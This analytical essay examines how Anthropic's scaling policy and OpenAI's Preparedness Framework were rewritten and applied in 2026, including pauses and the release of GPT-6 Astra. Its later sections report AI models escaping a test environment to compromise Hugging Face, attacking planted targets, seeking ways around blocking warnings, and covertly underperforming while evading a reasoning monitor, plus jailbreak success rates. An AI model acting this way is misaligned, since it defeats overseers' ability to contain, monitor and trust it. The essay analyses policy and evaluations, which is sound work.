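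Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards on almost any topic, than through theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing the model. The argument is reasonable for a thief who keeps the model, but an insider who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. A company should correct errors in its standard, but Anthropic made this change eight days before it had to meet the standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was correcting an error or gaming the standard.

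Even so, the rule affected what Anthropic built. In the post that introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the ASL-3 requirements pushed it to develop classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers for weapons-related content. When the company could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. If-then commitments are supposed to work this way, although these were safeguards the company was able to put in place.

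### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the company's two thresholds for automating AI research. Its updates page said that confidently ruling out this threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than the company would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to document a case about the risk of misalignment, and the company published a report on sabotage risks without waiting for a model to cross it. Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February.

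Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins with a table of four dangers. The first two are help with known chemical or biological weapons and help with novel ones. The third is sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, for instance inside an AI company. The fourth is the automation of research in fields where fast progress could upset international security. AI research is the field Anthropic currently tests. For each danger, the table lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry.

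The two columns are similar for known weapons, where Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. They differ greatly for automated research. Under the industry column, developers should have a strong argument that nobody, including users backed by the most capable states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic's own column lists ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, tests of the model's behaviour and a published report. The company wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry column on its own.

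Anthropic put its plans for better safeguards in a second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February, its goals included developing a way to attack Anthropic's own safeguards that would find more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws. Anthropic described the goals as public ones against which it would grade itself, not as "hard commitments". It may change them, but promises to try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it. By early April it had met two of the goals and replaced one of those two, starting security research projects, with more detailed targets for the projects.

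The third part, Risk Reports, is the most substantial new duty. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of its released models and some that it uses only in-house. The report must cover each model's abilities and safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve the report and decide whether development continues. If their case depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

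A Risk Report can have consequences inside Anthropic, but none are required. If Anthropic drops a safeguard it described in an earlier report, it must disclose noteworthy changes and make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. A missing required safeguard could halt training under earlier versions of the policy, while under version 3.0 Anthropic usually has to disclose the gap in its next report.

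Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the company's conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic then gives reviewers a nearly complete text and asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers can say publicly that Anthropic is wrong, but they cannot stop a release, and the company does not have to wait for their comments.

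### When Anthropic must still delay

The remaining stop conditions are in Appendix A of the policy, on competitors. It covers three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
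| There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out a common situation, in which Anthropic and a rival both have highly capable models and the rival's safeguards are weak. The first row does not apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second does not apply because not every competitor is careful. Anthropic may then continue, however dangerous its own model is, as long as it publishes its reasoning. This situation worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the developers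 with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The second row is also hard to satisfy because it depends on all the competitors. If there were four, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being able to make a strong argument for safety, the chance that all four could do so would be only 41 per cent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about measures that its rivals have reasons to keep secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

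Version 2.0 required Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards if it could not tell whether a model was safely below a threshold, but under Appendix A, Anthropic has no duty to delay if it cannot tell what its competitors are doing. A company in a close race will rarely have clear evidence about its rivals, so it will usually continue.

The Future of Life Institute summarizes the change as a promise to consider pausing, which is slightly too harsh because Anthropic has promised to delay in the first two situations. But Anthropic decides whether it is in one of them, and the obligation can end if competitors catch up or are careless.

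### Small revisions after the rewrite

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026, and two of those revisions changed the definition of a highly capable model. Outside review is mandatory when a model meets this definition. The first two rows of the table also depend on it, so a small change in wording can determine whether any stop condition applies.

Version 3.0 placed the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers asked whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from 2 April, specified the rate of progress and added that a model would also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than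 five times the cost.

Version 3.1 compared the rate of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4, from 8 July, requires progress to be double both that rate and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had observed before AI contributed much.

Suppose, for example, that effective compute once grew ninefold a year through human work alone. Human-led growth then slows to threefold a year, but AI tools bring the total back up to ninefold. People alone would now need two years to achieve ninefold growth, so AI has doubled the rate they would have managed without it. This could count as a doubling under version 3.1, but not under version 3.4, which would require double the old ninefold rate, or 81-fold growth a year.

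Anthropic says it made the change because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating pace. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may stay steady. This reasoning is coherent, but a company whose progress depends mostly on AI tools already has much of the sabotage risk that the policy describes. The revision makes the threshold harder to reach when AI is offsetting a slowdown. Anthropic made the revision after five months of discussing the threshold, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

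Version 3.3, from 26 May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old text covered models that could significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new text covers models that could stand in for scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. The revision lowers the required damage to harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but requires a more complete contribution from the model.

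Other changes strengthened outside oversight. Since version 3.2, from 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval of the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires the company to disclose every redaction. But it also lets Anthropic share the full text with as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, because the company wanted to restrict some sensitive material as it grew.

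In version 3.1, Anthropic also added that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even outside the situations in Appendix A. This does not commit Anthropic to pausing, and the company called it a clarification, since nothing had prevented it from pausing before.

### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of a broken promise

In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic gives three main reasons for the rewrite. The capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were low-risk, but passing them was not good evidence of high risk either. A large laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

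Second, Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but US policy moved towards competitiveness and growth, and the company's uncertainty weakened its case. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the higher levels. RAND says its strongest security standard, which would protect a model against the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies.

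Ambiguous tests are a good reason to stop relying on fixed scores, as Anthropic had already done in 2024. They are a weaker reason to give up the promise to pause, because the company could have kept treating unclear results as if the model had passed the threshold, as it did in 2025 when the extra safeguards were manageable. The disadvantage of acting alone is the stronger argument for the change, and the one Jared Kaplan emphasised to TIME. Anthropic also had the easier option of keeping the promise but defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could always comply. It says it rejected this because it would have undermined the intent of the policy.

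Critics, including commenters on the rewrite, said that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. The company's documents support them. Anthropic opened versions 2.1 and 2.2 by calling the 2023 policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, it wrote that the previous policy had committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". People who joined Anthropic or defended it to legislators because of this commitment had good reason to think it would hold under competition.

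Anthropic's defence is that the policy was always a "living document" with a procedure for amendments, which the company followed. Anthropic had also warned readers, through the emergency exit in version 1.0 and the footnote in version 2.0, that other developers' behaviour could matter. And it changed the rule before the rule required a pause. In version 3.0, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful developers continued, "has not yet arisen".

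On this evidence, Anthropic did not violate its policy by repealing the pause, but it withdrew a promise it had presented as unconditional. It did so as its models approached thresholds that it could no longer confidently say they had not crossed. Kydland and Prescott's theory of time inconsistency would predict this, since the promise was easy to keep in 2023 and much harder to keep in 2026. Following the amendment procedure did not help anyone who had relied on the promise. Basing a change on the footnote would have been fairer than repealing the general rule, as Anthropic did, because the footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards only if a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent protection or was about to.

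### Two decisions under the new policy

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that no pause was required. Under version 3.4, this conclusion is compatible with almost any level of risk, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and is also in one of the two competitive situations. The policy allows for serious risk without a pause, since under it Anthropic is to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its share of the industry's total is small.

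Anthropic's chief executive sounded more worried a month later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer and that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that safety work could keep up. The essay links to the August report as an example of Anthropic informing the public about risk. The report applied the company's rules, while the essay gave Amodei's opinion of what the situation called for, so the two are consistent. But if Amodei believes Anthropic should slow down and its policy requires no delay, a slowdown would have to come from something other than the policy.

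In November, Anthropic judged that its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold, for novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, posted that month, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. With the sixfold buffer dropped, a test may classify the current model correctly but give no warning about the next one.

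The judgement also mattered less than it would have under version 2.2 of the policy. That version required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards before it trained or released a model that crossed the threshold, so crossing it could have led to a stop. Under the new version, if Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic planned to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share what it learned with policymakers. It recommends much stronger security for such models, again at about the fourth RAND level, but only in the industry column.

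### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the delay as voluntary and unilateral. According to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's (2026) post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it then had. It therefore moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

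News reports described the announcement differently. The Associated Press story by Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, is about training. CNN's report by Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. These restrictions are separate, because a company that only delays pretraining can still sell finished models, while one that only pauses releases can keep training and using stronger models in-house.

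The third measure covers in-house use. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Of the three measures, this comes closest to a precise stop condition because it has a clear starting event and a fixed length. Two weeks is short, but it would give testers some time with each model before it was used to improve the next.

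No rule in version 3.4 appears to have required any of this. The first situation in Appendix A applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. Amodei wrote in the same announcement that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which makes such evidence hard to imagine. The second situation requires strong evidence that every relevant competitor could show that it had contained catastrophic risk, but Amodei was calling for new laws because he thought current protections across the industry fell short. In the third, Anthropic does not have to delay. The sentence added in version 3.1 allows a pause but does not require one. Amodei wrote that the company hoped to "formalize" its new steps over time, which suggests that it had not yet made them part of a standing rule.

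The decision resembles the rule that Anthropic repealed. In 2023 the company promised not to train the next generation of models until it had the security and safeguards they needed, and in November 2026 it held back the next generation for nearly the same reason. But while it set the 2023 condition publicly and in advance, in 2026 it chose the standard and applied it in the same season, then told the public once the delay was under way. The company also sets its own test for resuming. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

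The pause counts somewhat in favour of discretion, because a company without a binding rule paused for safety reasons in a close race, three months after concluding that its policy did not require a pause. But a voluntary pause gives outsiders no way to predict the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes does not. He calls the standard Anthropic sets for the rest of the industry "woefully inadequate".

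Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether Anthropic gave up much by delaying. One asked whether it might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another, Roger Dearnaley, pointed to other sacrifices in Amodei's essay, including moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work. A third thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Comparing Anthropic's use of computing power before and during the delay would settle most of this. The outside evaluators who began working inside the company in the autumn, with access like that of employees, may be able to make that comparison.

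Investors seem not to have minded the pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. In the commitment model described earlier, a company has no reason to avoid a pause that raises its value, so the rule would not need a large penalty to enforce it. However, one day's trading is weak evidence for a company that had been publicly traded for only eleven days. A six-week pause is also much shorter than the open-ended stop that the 2023 policy could have required.

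Amodei does not want the industry to depend on such decisions. He still calls a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But Ortutay reports that he also asked for laws to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such laws would resemble the rule Anthropic adopted for itself in 2023, but they would also bind its competitors, and Anthropic could not amend them.

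## OpenAI's Critical level and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it ever had to act on it. OpenAI still had a comparable rule in August 2026, when its tests suggested that an unreleased model might have reached Critical, the highest danger level in its safety framework. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It then declared the model Critical for cybersecurity and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

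### Four levels and two scores

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. It covered four risks: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each risk was rated low, medium, high or critical. In cybersecurity, a model rated medium might make skilled attackers more than twice as fast at key tasks. A model was rated critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help, or if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

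OpenAI gave each model two scores for each risk. For the pre-mitigation score, it tested the model without safeguards, including versions it had trained specially for misuse. For the post-mitigation score, it repeated the tests with the safeguards in place, again looking for the worst case. A high pre-mitigation score required OpenAI to tighten its security against theft. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

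If a model reached Critical, OpenAI needed safeguards that brought the score back down to High. Until it had them, OpenAI could do only work that made the model safer. It also needed dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. These requirements applied even if OpenAI only forecast that a model would reach Critical. In a hypothetical example, a better prompting technique led OpenAI's staff to project that a model would have Critical cyber ability within six months. OpenAI would stop training the model until the safeguards were in place, and outside auditors would confirm that they were good enough before the model reached Critical.

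A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will get a low post-mitigation score even if a determined attacker could easily get around the refusals. OpenAI later called the method "flawed". Its advantage was that the safeguards had to bring the score down to a level that OpenAI had defined in advance.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework but thought that its critical thresholds were too high and that it relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics.

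### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI replaced the text on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, changed most of the operative clauses.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
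| How safeguards count | OpenAI repeats the danger tests with safeguards in place | OpenAI judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Release | Score after safeguards must be medium or lower | Safeguards must be sufficient if the model is High or Critical |
| Further development | Score after safeguards must be high or lower | Safeguards must also be sufficient during development if the model is Critical |
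| When to test | Continually, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the scores | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible |
| A rival's unsafe release | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards under three conditions |

OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no operational part in its work. But medium had been the ceiling for release, so dropping it also removed the fixed target for safeguards. "Sufficiently minimize" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and OpenAI decides what that standard requires. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and liked its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he also pointed out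 that the sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The removal of persuasion attracted the most press attention, including *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). In 2023 OpenAI had counted a model as critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and had used a high persuasion score as an example of how the framework would delay a release. The 2025 version tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and now handles it through its rules against political manipulation and its investigations of misuse, so no degree of persuasive ability can stop a release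 under the framework. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the five criteria limit the framework to specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure.

OpenAI made the Critical level easier to reach in cybersecurity and harder to reach in AI research. In cybersecurity, a model now needs to exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" instead of in all software. In AI research, a model qualified in 2023 if it could do the research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a way to halve the computing power needed. The 2025 threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model's ability to escape and copy itself also counted as Critical in 2023, but OpenAI later made it a subject for further research,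 without a requirement to stop.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues that the new research threshold is too permissive and impossible to measure, because OpenAI defines neither a "generational" improvement nor "several months". It also notes that the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, listed outside evaluators for every tracked risk except self-improvement. The post proposes a halt when models can do tasks that take people two months, as determined by a test that an independent body would run.

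OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to "halt further development" at the Critical level of any of the three tracked risks until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Those safeguards must then sufficiently minimise the risk while development continues. But the framework describes safeguards and security controls only for High. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models yet and expected to update the framework before it did. It had therefore adopted a stop condition without defining the standard for ending the stop, and it had no obligation to publish that standard.

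The testing rules made this worse, because a limit on development is useful only if the company tests during development. OpenAI had replaced tests at fixed compute intervals with tests before release and at whatever earlier points it judged necessary. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which work as warning indicators. A score above a threshold prompts OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff appointed by the company's leadership, to look more closely. The group then makes a "holistic judgment" and sends a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who can also decide without it. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

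The full text also helps clarify the February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber ability, and the requirement does not mention autonomy. The neighbouring column, which describes the risk, mentions long-range autonomy. OpenAI interprets the requirement as applying only to models with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, which is a possible reading but not the natural one.

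### If a rival releases first

The 2025 framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and provide information to support that claim.

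OpenAI's provision is narrower than the footnote Anthropic added in 2024, which also applied when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. But its conditions may not restrain OpenAI much. If a rival's model blocked half of all harmful requests and OpenAI's blocked 95 per cent, OpenAI could let its figure fall to 60 per cent and still be more protective. It could also argue that overall risk had barely changed, since attackers already had the rival's model. That argument is weaker if OpenAI's model is more capable or has many more users.

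OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its announcements about Astra. It may not need to, because the Safety Advisory Group already considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. If a rival releases a model carelessly, the group can therefore accept weaker safeguards through its ordinary procedure, with no public acknowledgement.

### The pauses of August 2026

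In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not among them. In early August, members of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing research to improve security.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the previous night, after evaluations in the preceding few days, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In its 2023 example, OpenAI had imagined six months' warning. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and encrypted model weights, and let other work continue. It also began monitoring all agentic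 use of Astra for risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of smaller jobs. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

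The monitoring also had a stop condition. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is much clearer than the instruction at Critical, because it sets a deadline and makes pausing the default.

News reports tended to attribute the two-week pause to the framework, but OpenAI's own account is less clear. Fortune (2026), for example, noted that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at Critical and that this was the company's first pause for safety reasons. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training, including some for Astra, for two weeks "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its systems. It had also told reporters that the new safeguards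 were not a direct reaction to that incident. It gave no start or end date for the pause. The Critical threshold's effects are clearer in the measures of 7 August, when OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to all use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI restarted its largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. Four days later it formally designated Astra as Critical, the level at which the framework calls for a halt, and in the same post judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

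OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version seems to remain in force. OpenAI used that version's definition of Critical for Astra. The company had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but it released one without doing so.

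### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

The main evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts set a goal and supervised Astra without giving it any ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied the release, describes two of them. In the first, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser by chaining together previously unknown flaws. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

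Benchmark results supported this picture, though some were more reliable than others. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 known browser-engine flaws into working attacks. OpenAI warned that the model might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer ones. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two previously unknown flaws that it discovered during the test. On a test of escaping from the kinds of barriers OpenAI uses to contain its models, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one.

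The security company Irregular tested Astra separately. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems or devise complete new attacks on hardened targets. A browser and an operating system may not count as "many", and OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra was only High, but it chose the stricter classification. This counts against the worry that a company will always interpret a vague threshold in its own favour. However, the new safeguards were in place by 1 September, so the classification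 was less of a burden on OpenAI than it would have been on 7 August.

Outsiders would find the decision hard to reproduce. OpenAI published the scores that would have suggested a Critical model for its biology tests, but not for its cyber tests. On one biology test, which involves predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells, Astra scored 0.42 against an indicative threshold of 0.75.

### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

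OpenAI wanted protection against people who would misuse Astra and against Astra itself taking actions that nobody had authorised.

The model's own refusals are the first layer of protection against misuse. OpenAI tested them with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the cyber prompts, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If each prompt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tried 30 would have a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

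The other layers of protection therefore matter a great deal. OpenAI added classifiers that can block an answer while the model is writing it, and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. When it tested the whole system, it found new jailbreaks that drew out help with attacks, and it added protections against them. Four outside companies then looked for jailbreaks that defeated the safeguards without making the model much less capable, and found none. Their result is more reassuring because they knew more about the defences than ordinary users would, but they had limited time.

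The results on unauthorised actions were more mixed. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding test equipment, much like the situation behind the Hugging Face incident. Sol attacked the planted target in about 55 per cent of runs at its highest effort, and Astra never did. In another test, a warning blocked the model during office work. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

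However, Astra was better than Sol at hiding what it was doing. OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sabotaged answers but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes without writing down any reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

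These findings weaken the case for the safeguards but do not refute it. Astra hid its intentions mostly when OpenAI told it to, and a monitor with access to its actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack on the planted target. But the behavioural tests are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. Monitoring also runs while the model works, so a harmful action may finish before the system intervenes. One older programming interface has no misalignment monitoring.

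The Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public received a summary that left out details attackers could use. Irregular, the UK institute and the jailbreak testers supplied evidence, but OpenAI gave none of them a veto.

### What OpenAI released, and to whom

GPT-6 Astra went on general release on 3 September with most of its offensive abilities blocked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported at launch that users could use the model for defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but not to create attacks.

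OpenAI first gave more advanced access to a small group of testers and planned to extend it, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to security organisations and to individuals who verified their identity. The standard model completed 2.4 per cent of requests to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 per cent. Defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, but attackers could use them too. The safety of the advanced version therefore depends largely on how well OpenAI checks its users.

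Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to show that safeguards reduced Astra's cyber risk from critical to medium. The standard version might have passed, since OpenAI repeated ExploitBench using previously reported jailbreaks and found no qualifying attacks. The Daybreak Blue version would have had to rely on a provision that let OpenAI count restricting a model to trusted users as a safeguard. Either way, OpenAI would have had to publish a risk level, which readers could have compared with its definition.

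### Did the rule work?

There is a good case that it did. OpenAI acted as soon as it could not rule out Critical. It accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Astra had better protection in September than it would have had in early August. This is how an if-then commitment should work. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took this view. As quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing is about companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than about a fixed delay.

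The case against is that Critical had come to mean a list of safeguards that OpenAI wrote and assessed itself. Nobody outside the company could have known on 7 August what would end the halt, or on 28 August whether OpenAI had met the condition. The halt was also partial, because work that met the new controls continued, whereas the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that it specified the standard internally at once, so the full halt ended almost as soon as it began, but nobody could check this without a published standard.

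The delay was too short to show how OpenAI would treat an expensive rule. With the invented figures in the earlier commitment model, three weeks of lost sales would cost about $42 million, less than the $50 million cost of amending the rule, so even a company that cared only about money would have kept it. Complying may also have helped OpenAI keep its researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of them would have left without a pause. He considered the effort legitimate, but expected its length and strength to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment from inside a company.

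It is also unclear how much of the delay the rule caused. The Hugging Face incident alone would have given OpenAI strong reasons to tighten its security, and OpenAI linked the two-week training pause to that incident. The threshold probably led to the formal review, the announcement of 7 August and the extra controls on Astra, which is more than a warning indicator would have guaranteed. But the most important decision was whether the safeguards were sufficient, and the framework left OpenAI almost as free to decide that as it would have been without a rule.

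Self-improvement could be a harder test. OpenAI reported on 3 September that Astra had not even reached High for this risk, a level equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had, by its own measures, met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. An intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, so the statements are compatible. But OpenAI sets the boundary between the two, and reaching Critical would mean halting the project that it describes as a central goal.

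### From company rules to shared limits

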